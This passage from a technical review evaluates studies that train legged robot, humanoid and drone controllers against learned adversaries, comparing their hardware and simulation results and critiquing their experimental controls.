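Each version of the policy thus faced an adversary trained against it. The original lost its balance at 3 degrees, while the retrained version stayed upright at 5. Since the new adversaries had failed to topple the retrained policy, its survival on hardware is less surprising than the original's fall. But they may have failed because the search was poor. The one-sided pushing experiment is a reason to run several independent searches before calling a weakness repaired, and Shi and colleagues note that their method can't guarantee finding every weakness. They also never attacked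 the 208 height measurements, which make up most of the Miki policy's inputs.

Two indoor tests compared the original and retrained policies on the same robot, one on a wet, slippery whiteboard and the other on a soft mattress. When disturbed, the original policy quickly lost its balance, while the retrained policy reacted more strongly and recovered. These tests are useful evidence because nobody designed the surfaces to resemble the adversary's attacks, although the forces the adversary applied to the feet were meant to imitate slipping.

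Outdoors, the retrained policy crossed rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain roads covered with small rocks. Shi and colleagues do not describe running the original policy outdoors for comparison. The Miki policy was already built for caves and snowy mountains, so these walks mainly show that retraining did no harm.

This evidence goes further than the Aliengo evidence in the previous section, which included no comparison policy on hardware. But Shi and colleagues report the hardware results only as successes and failures, without the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate for either policy. They also give no measured size for the operator's disturbances, which were the only hardware test of resistance to forces, although the adversary used in retraining applied forces throughout.

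Counted trials are feasible on this family of robots. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), which changes the order of training situations and uses no adversary, tests its policies on a real ANYmal-D climbing and descending stairs. It compares three training runs per method, with matched random seeds and no selection on hardware. Each policy makes 50 trips up and down the same staircase at the same commanded speed, and the main measure is how often the lower legs touch the steps. A similar protocol for the whiteboard and mattress tests would have measured how much the retraining helped.

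### Later attacks on quadrupeds

Much of the later work on finding weaknesses in quadruped policies has been done only in simulation. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains attacks on simulated ANYmal and Aliengo robots, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does so on flat ground and in a field of obstacles.

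Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, address adversaries that settle on one strategy. Their search builds a collection of terrains that defeat a controller in different ways, including some they hadn't expected. Training on those terrains improved learned controllers, again on simulated robots.

Security researchers sometimes overstate what the ANYmal experiment showed. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) presents it as proof that attackers can systematically exploit weak moments in a robot's stride, and suggests that they could time their attacks from video. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether timing within the stride mattered, and their adversary received the robot's full internal state, which a camera can't supply.

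## Do adversarially trained humanoids fall less often in real tests?

On a real Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 joints, an adversarially trained policy completed 84% to 95% of its crossings of difficult ground, depending on the terrain, while a policy trained with random disturbances completed 47% to 82%. Zhang, Cao and colleagues report these results in *Keep on Going* (2026), the conference version of their preprint on selective attacks. They ran both policies on the same robot and counted the trials, while neither the Aliengo nor the ANYmal study did both. The tests measure how well each policy copes with terrain, because nobody deliberately pushed the robot or attacked its software.

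### An attacker that pays for every strike

Zhang and colleagues apply their method, SA2RT (selective adversarial attack for robust training), to two tasks. In the first, the robot follows speed commands over uneven ground. Its policy receives a laser-scanned map of 121 terrain height points in a one-metre square around the robot. In the second, the robot copies whole-body motions recorded from people, including dances.

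The attacker is a second network. It receives everything the walking policy receives, plus information that only a simulator can supply, such as the body's true speed. At any control step, Zhang and colleagues let it

- add errors to the readings from the robot's body,
- stretch and shift the height map (in the walking task only),
- add errors to the policy's output,
- rescale the gains of the joint controllers, which set how hard each motor works to correct an error, and
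- rescale the joint torques.

The last two imitate motors that are weaker or stiffer than the simulated ones. The attacker applies no external forces, unlike the disturber used to train the Aliengo.

It also chooses when to attack. Write *b* = 1 for a step that it attacks and *b* = 0 for a step that it leaves alone. If δₛ is the error added to the policy's input *s* and δₐ the error added to its output, the robot carries out the action

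$$a_t = \pi(s_t + b_t\,\delta_{s,t}) + b_t\,\delta_{a,t}$$

The attacker tries to collect as much reward as it can while attacking at most *N* steps of a run:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R^{\text{adv}}_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t b_t \le N$$

To make this trainable, Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a fee λ for each attacked step:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(R^{\text{adv}}_t-\lambda\, b_t\big)\Big]$$

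The attacker's reward depends only on the robot's stability:

$$R^{\text{adv}} = c_1\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{fall}} + c_2(\theta_r^2+\theta_p^2) + c_3(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_4\,v_z^2$$

The adversary earns reward for a fall, for sideways and forward tilt (θ), for the speed of that tilt (ω) and for vertical movement of the body (*v*).

The penalty for each attacked step determines when the attacker acts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fall is worth 10 points to the attacker and the penalty is 0.1. On flat ground, attacking for one step raises the chance of a fall by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.05 points, so the attacker does nothing. As the robot reaches a staircase, the same attack raises the chance by 20 percentage points, which is worth 2 points, so the attacker acts. With a penalty of 0.001 it would attack on flat ground as well, and with a penalty of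 10 it would never attack.

Zhang and colleagues tried attack penalties from 0.001 to 10 on the motion-copying task. As the penalty rose, the share of attacked steps dropped sharply. The trained policy's performance improved up to a penalty of about 0.1 and then got worse, because the adversary attacked too rarely to provide much useful training.

The formula does make the attacker behave as intended. The attacker held back when the simulated G1 walked on flat ground, then attacked for a few steps as the robot prepared to climb stairs, causing a fall. It also attacked more often on harder terrain, and more often during dancing than during plain walking.

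The Aliengo study penalized the disturber for every newton of force, but here the penalty is the same for a tiny error as for one at the limit, so the attacker gains little by keeping errors small. Zhang and colleagues add the smoothness penalty from the ANYmal study to keep the attacks realistic, but the on-off switch partly defeats it because an error can still appear at full size from one control step to the next.

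### Why constant attacks made the policy over-cautious

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built a second attacker with the same abilities but no penalty for using them. It perturbed the robot at every step and was better than the first attacker at making the robot fail, but training against it helped the robot less.

They explain this in two ways. First, a constant attacker also disturbs the robot when it is hard to topple, so the policy gets little concentrated practice at the dangerous moments. Second, because the disturbance never stops, the states the policy encounters in training become less like those of normal walking. The policy can then raise its reward by always moving defensively, without learning to recover at the foot of a staircase.

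The simulated results fit this account. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against each attacker at one, two, three and four times the perturbation limits, then tested them without perturbations. Policies trained against the constant attacker lost performance faster as the limits grew, and ended up losing more than policies trained with random perturbations. Those trained against the selective attacker declined more slowly.

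The ANYmal team had the same problem and limited its attacker by exposing only 5% of the robots to it. Zhang and colleagues instead limit theirs over time. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same robot.

### Opposed goals that don't cancel out

RARL trains the adversary and the protagonist with zero-sum rewards. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversary trained this way isn't guaranteed to keep improving, and that a policy facing a weak adversary overfits to it. The ANYmal adversary also did poorly with this kind of reward.

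Their attacker instead maximises its own expected reward minus the motion policy's:

$$\max_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}\; V^{\text{adv}}(s) - V^{m}(s)$$

Separate networks estimate *V*ᵃᵈᵛ, the future attack reward from state *s*, and *V*ᵐ, the future motion reward. An attack becomes more likely if it raises the chance of a fall, worsens the robot's performance, or does both. The motion policy maximises only its own reward, so the game is not zero-sum.

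The two networks train in turns, as in RARL, but the attacker goes first in each cycle. The attacker starts with random weights, while the motion policy starts from a version that can already do its task.

Starting adversarial training from a competent policy probably matters a good deal. A humanoid that can't yet walk falls even when nothing disturbs it, so an adversary would have no specific weaknesses to find.

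### Ninety-four per cent, then zero

The baseline in this study is better than most because Zhang and colleagues trained it with random perturbations from the same space, and with the same limits, as the attacker's. They trained a third policy without perturbations. They tested all three in simulation under random perturbation and under the learned attack, and report a single success rate for both tasks together.

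| Test condition | Trained without perturbation | Trained with random perturbation | Trained against the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attack | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

Under random perturbation, the second and third policies are too close to tell apart because their reported spreads (5.7 and 2.1 points) overlap. Under the learned attack, the randomized policy failed every time. It had trained on errors of the same kind and size, so the failures came from the attacker's choice of which errors to apply and when.

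The 95.7% figure needs more caution because Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they trained a new attacker against the finished policy, as the ANYmal team did, or reused the one from the policy's training. If they reused it, the figure shows only that the policy had learned to handle the attacker it trained against.

In simulation without perturbations, the adversarially trained walking policy missed its commanded speed by 0.19 metres per second on average, compared with 0.25 for the randomized policy. It also turned more accurately and kept the robot's body more level.

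### Slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass

For the hardware test, Zhang and colleagues built a course that included slopes of 22 degrees and stairs 16 centimetres high. They tested each policy on each terrain in five groups of ten trials. The table gives each success rate, followed by its reported spread.

| Terrain | Random perturbation | Learned attacker | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
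| Slopes | 54% ± 6.9 | 90% ± 3.7 | 36 |
| Stairs | 47% ± 7.5 | 84% ± 5.4 | 37 |
| Gravel | 71% ± 4.3 | 93% ± 2.1 | 22 |
| Sand | 73% ± 4.5 | 90% ± 2.0 | 17 |
| Grass | 82% ± 4.9 | 95% ± 1.6 | 13 |

Averaged over the five terrains, the randomized policy succeeded in 65% of crossings and the adversarially trained policy in 90%, so failures fell from about 35 in 100 to about 10. The paper's headline improvement of 40% is this 25-point gain relative to the randomized policy's 65%.

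If each success rate comes from 50 trials, chance alone would very rarely produce the gaps on slopes and stairs, but it could more easily produce the gap on grass. However, 50 trials can yield only even percentages, and half of the ten success rates are odd. Either the number of trials wasn't always 50 or the scoring was more complicated than pass and fail. The 2025 preprint, which used 20 trials per terrain, has the same ranking and similar gaps.

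The robot's behaviour makes the gain more believable. Zhang and colleagues saw fewer trips and slips on stairs and slopes with the adversarially trained policy. The course also had thin ridges where one terrain joined the next, which the laser map often missed. The randomized policy frequently tripped and fell there, while the adversarially trained one kept its balance. Training with false height maps should better prepare a policy for ground that the map gets wrong. Both policies were trained with false maps, so if that training explains the difference, the adversarially trained policy benefited from meeting the errors at the worst moments.

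Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the best hardware evidence so far that training a legged robot against a learned adversary works better than training it with random disturbances, but it has weaknesses. The adversarial phase continued from an already trained policy, and they don't report giving the baseline the same additional training. They also don't report how many separately trained policies they tested on the robot. If they tested only one of each, a lucky training run could account for part of the gap.

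A second limitation is that the constant-attack baseline was not tested on hardware, so the claim that training against selective attacks works better than training against constant ones rests on simulation. A baseline trained with random errors in a small fraction of steps would also have helped separate the benefit of attacking rarely from the benefit of attacking at the right time.

The simulated attack defeated the randomized policy every time, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run it on the real G1. They could have done so in software, as the ANYmal team had. They also report no pushes, pulls or added loads. The real tests show that training against false signals helps a humanoid cross rough ground, but not how the robot would respond to a shove or to the attack it had trained against.

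### A two-minute dance

The second hardware test used the motion-copying policies. The robot had to follow a 120-second dance while Zhang and colleagues measured how far each joint strayed from its target angle. Under the randomized policy, errors built up until the robot lost its balance and stopped after 65 seconds. The adversarially trained policy finished the dance with 32% less tracking error.

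The paper doesn't specify whether the 32% covers only the 65 seconds that both policies completed. That would be the fair comparison, because the randomized policy's errors were largest just before it stopped.

The reported results cover one run per policy. A single fall at 65 seconds might reflect a weakness at one step of the dance, a bad start or a worn patch of floor. The test's length is still useful, because most push tests last a few seconds and can't reveal errors that accumulate slowly. Ten repetitions per policy would have taken less than an hour of dancing and shown whether the randomized policy always stops near the same point.

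### Arms against legs

A humanoid's swinging arms upset its balance, and walking shakes its arms. *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALMI, a method based on this interaction. The team, which is not the one that attacked the ANYmal, divided control of a full-size Unitree H1-2 between two policies. One moves the 12 leg joints and is rewarded for following speed commands. The other moves nine joints in the waist and arms and is rewarded for copying human motions.

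On paper, ALMI is a pair of games like RARL's, with one policy for the legs, πˡ, and one for the upper body, πᵘ:

$$\max_{\pi^{l}}\min_{\pi^{u}} V^{l}(\pi^{l},\pi^{u}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\pi^{u}}\min_{\pi^{l}} V^{u}(\pi^{l},\pi^{u})$$

*V*ˡ is the expected walking reward and *V*ᵘ the expected motion-copying reward. In the first game the upper body acts to make the legs fail, and in the second the legs act to disrupt the arm movements. Shi and colleagues prove that a simple learning rule gets close to a solution. Their proof assumes each policy is a table of probabilities over a finite list of actions, but the robot's networks output continuous joint angles.

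The policies that reached the robot came from a different procedure, with no trained attacker. Solving both games would take four networks, so Shi and colleagues keep two and search for difficult commands instead. To train the legs, they proceed as follows:

1. They play recorded human motions on the simulated upper body, note how long the robot stays up during each one, and sort the motions from easiest to hardest.
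2. They train the legs while the upper body performs a group of 40 easy motions.
3. If the robots survive for at least 80% of the maximum time on average, training moves on to the next 40 motions. If not, it moves back by 80.
4. Once the legs can handle the hardest motions, the arm movements grow by 5% of their full size and the sequence begins again.

The upper body then trains while the legs follow speed commands whose range widens as the arms improve. Three rounds took about 17 hours.

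ALMI's "adversary" is a list of human movements ordered by difficulty, and no network in its training is rewarded for toppling the robot. Its results are therefore better evidence about ordering practice by difficulty than about learned opponents.

Shi and colleagues did try a learned opponent, which controlled the upper body. Without limits on its actions, it ended runs early or struck the robot's own legs. When they limited its actions, at two strengths, the resulting walking policies survived none of the simulated tests. In another version, each policy maximised its own reward minus a share of the other's. With a small share on both sides, the robot survived 96.1% of tests, close to ALMI's 97.2%, but its error in turning speed was three times as large. Survival dropped to 35.2% with a larger share for the upper body, and training failed when the legs' share was large.

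These failures make the G1 result more interesting, since an attacker with full access to a humanoid's signals didn't ruin training. The limits on each error, the penalty and the competent starting policy probably all helped, but no experiment has tested them separately.

In the hardest simulated setting, with rough ground and external pushes, ALMI scored 97.2% and a single policy controlling the whole body scored 94.9%. A version of ALMI that drew motions at random and at full size scored 84.8%. This version is the closest to a control with random disturbances, and its lower score supports ordering the motions by difficulty. The leg policies from the first, second and third rounds scored 87.4%, 92.3% and 97.2%, but the later policies had also trained for longer.

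Shi and colleagues ran their policies zero-shot on the real H1-2, but they did not count falls or test a rival method on the hardware. The robot walked in all directions while moving its arms, and it handled objects while a person controlled the arms with a virtual-reality headset. Shi and colleagues show photographs of the real robot beside the simulated one. They also report, without numbers, that playing back arm motions directly was more accurate when the robot stood still, while the learned arm policy was more stable when it walked. Their abstract presents robust locomotion as a result on both the simulated and the real robot, but they give measurements only for the simulated one.

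### Carrying weights and hanging from a rope

In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) also split control of a humanoid between an upper-body and a lower-body policy. They describe the training as adversarial, but each policy maximises its own reward and neither gains when the other fails. The hard disturbances come from random forces on the hands and a simulated spring and damper that pulls on the body like a rope. The team limits how far the upper-body policy may depart from the recorded motion, because they found that the interaction between the two policies could otherwise make training collapse.

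They compared four policies on a real G1 with a one-kilogram weight in one hand or in each.

| Policy | Arm error, one weight | Speed error, one weight | Arm error, two weights | Speed error, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.16 rad | 0.40 m/s | 0.39 rad | 0.41 m/s |
| Arms replay recorded motions | 0.28 rad | 0.49 m/s | 0.53 rad | 0.50 m/s |
| Full method without the upper-body policy | 0.45 rad | 0.58 m/s | 0.64 rad | 0.57 m/s |
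| Full method without force training | 0.40 rad | 0.43 m/s | 0.54 rad | 0.44 m/s |

Removing the upper-body policy raised the speed error by about 0.17 metres per second, so training the arms and legs together seemed to help the legs. But without that policy, the arms also moved without reacting to the load. Arms that adjust to a weight disturb the legs less whether or not they were trained as an opponent, so the benefit may not come from adversarial training. Force training improved the arms but hardly changed walking speed.

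Dong and colleagues don't count falls in their physical-robot tests. The closest they come is a trial in which a rope lifted the robot off the ground, held it while it worked and set it down again. Only the full method completed the trial. The baseline reacted to the rope's normal swing with violent movements, as if the robot were losing its balance. The 250-newton shoves took place only in simulation.

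### Opponents and pushes in 2026

*RoboStriker* (2026) trains humanoid boxers by self-play, in which each policy's opponent is another learned policy with its own body. A boxer trained by ordinary self-play beat one trained on a stationary target in 88.6% of bouts, and a boxer trained with the full method beat the same target-trained boxer in 95.4%. Practice against an opponent that fights back clearly teaches boxing, but a win rate depends on the opponent and doesn't measure how often a robot would fall when someone bumps into it.

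The word "adversarial" is misleading here too. In *ADP* (2026), short for adversarial dynamics priors, it refers to matching reference dynamics, much as adversarial motion priors match reference movements. No opponent disturbs the humanoid.

Humanoids trained without an opponent have been through the kind of test that the G1 study left out. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports zero-shot walking on the TOCABI humanoid after training with disturbed joint torques. *ADAPT* (2026) trains a G1 policy for 15,000 rounds of ordinary walking, then for 20,000 rounds with external forces and torques on the torso and hands. The policy also uses a running estimate of the disturbance, and the tests include external forces on the real robot. Zhang and colleagues could test their two walking policies in a similar way on the same model of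 robot.

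## What have flight tests of adversarially trained controllers shown?

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022), Zhai, Luo and colleagues trained a controller for a quadrotor (a four-propeller drone) against a learned adversary in simulation. They then flew the drone past two racing gates with no further training, with loads of up to 98.68 grams. On two of its three axes, the drone followed its commands more accurately than with a conventional controller. They flew no other learned controller, so the flights show that the policy transferred to a real drone, but not that the adversary helped.

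The method, named DICARL after the constraint in the paper's title, is meant to keep a strong adversary from ruining the training of a machine that is hard to stabilise.

### Why a strong adversary wins too early

A quadrotor stays level only because its controller keeps correcting it. An inverted double pendulum, two hinged rods balanced on end, needs the same constant correction. On such systems an adversary learns faster than the protagonist, the controller it is trained against, because almost any push tips the rods over while balancing them takes precise timing.

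If the adversary wins every run, the recorded data consist mostly of falls. The protagonist rarely reaches the near-balance states where it most needs practice. Its reward also becomes uninformative, because every action it tries ends in a similar fall.

The usual remedy is to weaken the adversary by hand, letting it act less often, push less hard or learn more slowly. Zhai and colleagues consider a good trade-off hard to find this way, because an adversary weak enough to keep training stable may teach the protagonist little. They constrain both agents instead.

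### A limit on instability

The constraint uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that is never negative and works like stored energy. For a marble in a bowl, the marble's height would do. If the number keeps falling whatever the starting point, the system settles down. A controller facing disturbances can't make it fall at every step, so control theorists allow it to rise by an amount that depends on the disturbance. The resulting rule is a dissipation inequality:

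$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')] - F(s) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lambda^2\|\omega\| - \|r\|\big)$$

*F* is the Lyapunov function, *s* and *s′* are the states before and after a step, ω is the adversary's disturbance and *r* is the reward. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much effect a disturbance of a given size may have. Long and colleagues later used this H-infinity idea on the Aliengo.

For example, with invented numbers, let λ² be 4, the disturbance 0.5 and the size of the reward 1. The right-hand side is then ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so *F* may rise by at most 0.5 in that step. A rise from 3.0 to 4.2 would exceed that limit by 0.7. With no disturbance, *F* would have to fall by at least 0.5.

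DICARL subtracts any violation from the objective of both agents:

$$\Delta L = F(s') - F(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|r\| - \lambda^2\|\omega\|\big)$$

$$\text{protagonist: } \max\; G - \alpha\,\Delta L \qquad\qquad \text{adversary: } \max\; -G - \alpha\,\Delta L$$

*G* is the protagonist's ordinary learning objective and α is the weight of the constraint. The protagonist must earn reward and keep the system stable, while the adversary must reduce the reward without making the system much more unstable than its push accounts for.

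The allowance grows with the force of the push, so the constraint most restricts an adversary that does great damage with little force. The Aliengo's disturber was instead penalized for every newton, which encouraged such attacks.

No one can write down a Lyapunov function for most robots, so Zhai and colleagues train a third neural network to estimate one. In each round, the protagonist and adversary act together in the simulator. The protagonist and the Lyapunov network learn from the recorded runs, and then the adversary learns while the Lyapunov network is frozen.

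DICARL's program doesn't closely match its theory. The theorem requires *F* to be non-negative and to lie between two fixed multiples of the reward, but the Lyapunov network learns to predict the advantage that PPO assigns to each action. An advantage is often negative, and a high one is good, whereas a high Lyapunov value means the system is far from settled. Zhai and colleagues cite a proof that estimating the function from data does no harm to H-infinity controllers, but that doesn't make an advantage a Lyapunov function, so the case for DICARL depends on its results.

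*Taming the Adversary* argues that constraints like this one also add tuning and computation. Its alternative scores the adversary by dividing the damage it causes by the squared size of its pushes, so a bigger push raises the score only if the damage grows by a larger factor than the squared size.

### A hundred combinations of wrong masses

Zhai and colleagues first compared five training methods on four of the simulated bodies that RARL had used. They changed the masses of two body parts, each to one of ten values between 0.1 and 1.9 times the original, for 100 combinations in total. A controller passed a combination if it failed in fewer than 2% of runs. The table gives the number of combinations passed, averaged over controllers trained from seven random starts.

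| Training method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Noisy actions | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Domain randomization | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| DICARL | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

In noisy-action training, the adversary interferes with the protagonist's motor commands instead of applying forces to its body. Policies trained this way did worse than ordinarily trained ones on three of the four bodies. Zhai and colleagues suggest that, in a robot with several joints, a disturbance in the motors may not resemble a change of mass.

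Domain randomization is a strong baseline because it trained on the same range of masses that the test used. It beat RARL on three bodies and lost to DICARL on three. It did worse than ordinary training on the double pendulum, where some of the random masses made the rods top-heavy and very hard to balance. DICARL's largest gain was on the hopper, but that is also where the results of both RARL and DICARL fluctuated most when the adversary's force limit changed.

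In a second experiment, Zhai and colleagues tested the reason for the constraint by training RARL and DICARL with adversary limits from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pendulums, once the limit passed a certain point, RARL's performance dropped quickly and it no longer learned a stable controller. DICARL handled stronger adversaries. The limit made little difference on the half-cheetah, which is hard to knock over. The constraint therefore seems to help most on unstable machines, which is a reason to try it on a quadrotor.

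### The racing gates

The policy that flew is a rate controller, the innermost layer of a drone's flight software. It makes the drone roll (tip sideways), pitch (tip forwards or backwards) and yaw (turn like a compass needle) at the commanded speeds.

Zhai and colleagues trained three rate controllers in the flight simulator GymFc, one with ordinary PPO, one with noisy actions and one with DICARL. They then added 10% random noise to the motor signals. The DICARL controller overshot the commanded turning speed least in pitch and roll, and used gentler motor commands than the other two. All three controllers oscillated badly in yaw.

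Zhai and colleagues tested only the DICARL policy on a real drone, which had a QAV250 frame and a Pixhawk flight computer. The drone flew a two-gate course three times, once with no load, once with 63.3 grams and once with 98.68 grams. They report that it crossed both gates smoothly and quickly each time.

The heavier load weighs about 1 newton and, by the rule of thumb they quote, adds between 1 and 10 watts to the power needed to hover. But other parts of the flight software handle most of that extra weight, because they set the drone's total thrust. For a rate controller, a load mainly adds resistance to turning, and a steady twist if it hangs off-centre, so the loads tested the drone more than the network.

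In a separate comparison on the real drone, Zhai and colleagues measured how far the actual turning speed strayed from the commanded one, with a PID controller as the baseline. A PID controller is a standard formula that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. This one came from a hardware-in-the-loop set-up, in which a real flight computer controls a simulated aircraft.

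| Normalised average error | PID | DICARL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.3595 | 0.2206 | 39% lower |
| Roll | 0.3168 | 0.1158 | 63% lower |
| Yaw | 0.0514 | 0.0721 | 40% higher |

The paper calls the yaw result competitive, but yaw is worse by about the same proportion as pitch is better. The yaw result also matches the simulation, where every learned controller oscillated in yaw.

The turning speeds requested of DICARL were mostly larger than those requested of the PID controller, which Zhai and colleagues take as proof that DICARL responds faster. But in most drones an outer loop sets the commanded turning speed according to how far the drone is from its desired tilt, so larger commands can also mean that the drone has a larger tilt error to correct.

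Unequal commands also make the errors harder to compare. If normalising means dividing by the size of the command, an error of 10 degrees per second counts as 10% when the command is 100 degrees per second but 5% when it is 200. Giving both controllers the same recorded sequence of commands would have avoided this problem.

Even a clear win over the PID controller would be weak evidence that the adversary helped, because a PPO policy trained without one might have won too. The PPO and noisy-action policies already existed for this drone, and flying them would have shown whether DICARL still overshot less outside the simulator. The researchers could also have injected the 10% motor noise into the real drone's software, much as Jian and colleagues did with the D'Claw hand.

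### A simulated Cessna

Later work on adversarial training for aircraft has better experimental controls but no flight tests. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, applied RARL to a detailed model of a 4.9-kilogram propeller plane with a 2.12-metre wingspan. They say this is, to their knowledge, the first use of RARL to train stabilising controllers for small uncrewed aircraft, although DICARL had already adapted RARL for a quadrotor.

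The plane has to follow figure-eight paths in winds of 3 to 7 metres per second, plus gusts. The adversary changes six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine how strongly the air pushes and twists the plane. Marquis and colleagues used flight data to set limits on the size and speed of these changes. The allowed changes therefore cover errors that the model of this plane actually has, which makes the limits more realistic than a force limit chosen by trial.

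The comparison is also careful. The baseline policies trained with random changes to the coefficients, within the same limits. Marquis and colleagues trained four policies for each setting and tested each policy in 1,000 simulated flights. The test adversary had trained against a separate, conventional controller, so none of the policies had encountered it before.

| Training | Rounds | Mean path error | Largest path error (average) |
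|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Learned adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Learned adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 100 rounds, the adversarially trained policies performed worst, probably because they hadn't yet learned to fly against an opponent that was also improving. After 500 rounds, they performed best. The gain is clearest for the largest errors, where even the worst of the four adversarially trained policies (6.76 metres) beat the best policy trained with random changes (6.92 metres). The two groups' mean errors overlap slightly.

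Marquis and colleagues also trained one adversarial policy for 1,000 rounds and compared it with the conventional controller, which they computed from the plane's equations. Under adversarial changes, the policy's mean path error was 2.77 metres and the conventional controller's was 5.96 metres. They didn't include a policy trained with random changes for 1,000 rounds, so this comparison doesn't show that training against an adversary caused the lower error.

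The adversary's reward did not discourage large changes, and in an example flight the adversary stayed near its limits most of the time. It began to oscillate as the plane came out of a turn, perhaps because the controllers were more vulnerable then. Marquis and colleagues leave flight tests to future work.

### A simulated Crazyflie in a gale

Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, also tested their controller only in simulation. The drone is modeled on the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadrotor, and has to follow a moving target while the adversary pushes it along three axes. The adversary incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the force.

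The researchers compared their method, RDDPG, with four standard learning algorithms in random winds, over 500 runs per condition. In winds of up to 5 metres per second, DDPG, one of the standard algorithms, stayed closest to the target, with an average error of 12 to 13 centimetres against 16 to 17 for RDDPG. In winds of up to 20 metres per second, RDDPG's error was 21 to 22 centimetres and DDPG's was 35 to 37.

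The other policies had trained only in random winds of up to 5 metres per second, because Lee and Lee found that they learned nothing useful in stronger ones. This supports the idea that a learned adversary penalised for the force it applies makes it possible to train against stronger disturbances. But Lee and Lee don't report raising the wind limit gradually, which prevented a similar collapse in the Aliengo study. The comparison is therefore between a policy trained against strong disturbances and several that were not.

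They also evaluated the H-infinity ratio, defined here as the cost divided by the squared disturbance. They report that RDDPG had the lowest ratio, but on one path in the strongest wind its ratio was 140, compared with 77 for DDPG.

The simulated wind speeds may not match real ones. The simulator adds the disturbance to the drone's equations as a force, and Lee and Lee don't explain how they convert metres per second into newtons. A real Crazyflie probably couldn't hold its position in a wind of 20 metres per second, which is gale force.

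### Learned wind over a rough sea

*Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot arm on a ship's deck that catches a drone in mid-air. An adversary controls the wind, which also raises the waves that move the arm. To stop the adversary from winning too often, the software adjusts the turbulence until the adversary wins about 30% of the time.

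The study trained ten policies per method and tested them all in the kind of random turbulence used to train the baseline, which should have favoured the baseline.

| Sea state | Trained with learned wind | Trained with random wind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (calm) | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| 7 (not in training) | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| 8 (not in training) | 79.3% | 65.4% |
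| 10 (not in training) | 60.0% | 45.9% |

The median success rates are almost equal in familiar conditions and diverge only in the roughest seas. Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues observed that the adversarially trained policy took a few seconds longer and crashed less often.

The learned wind may not explain the gap. Only the adversarial method adjusted turbulence automatically, while the baseline trained at two fixed levels, so the adversarially trained policies may have practised in rougher air. The baseline was also weak, since a third set of policies, trained only in sea state 4 with no adversary and no gradual increase in difficulty, did better in the unfamiliar seas. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, compared five training winds and found that simple random gusts worked best, but none of the five came from a learned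 adversary.

Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues haven't run live tests, but they expect the adversarial policy to do better in them. Other studies also lack flight tests. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control* (2021) describes training with adversarial actions and discusses transfer to real drones only as a possibility. *ARMOR* (2025) reports that its controller, trained without an adversary, crashed much less often than a RARL controller under unfamiliar sensor attacks, but the comparison used only one simulator.

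### Real wind without an adversary, and real opponents without wind

Very few flight tests from 2025 and 2026, if any, combine a learned disturbance agent with measured wind, although researchers can already fly drones in measured wind. *GustPilot* (2026) flew a 50-gram Crazyflie through air driven by ducted fans at up to 7 metres per second. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) flew a Crazyflie in wind that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second, with an average position error of 8.8 centimetres, compared with 9.4 to 11.0 for rival methods. Neither relies on a learned adversary for its robustness. Flying two existing policies in front of the same fans, one trained against learned wind and one against random gusts, would be a modest experiment.

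*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) reports a drone that flew precisely in wind-tunnel winds of up to 12.1 metres per second. The word "adversarially" in the name of its learning algorithm refers to how the software learns features of the airflow that hold in every wind, not to an adversary that pushes the drone.

Some controllers flown on real drones were trained against a different kind of learned opponent, another drone. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, trained a pursuer and an evader in simulation and flew both on 40-gram Crazyflies with no further training. They tallied the outcomes of all 42 flights. The main pursuer caught evaders that hovered or circled in all ten attempts, and its own training partner in all five. It caught an evader trained with a rival method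 in two of five flights and left the flying area in two others.

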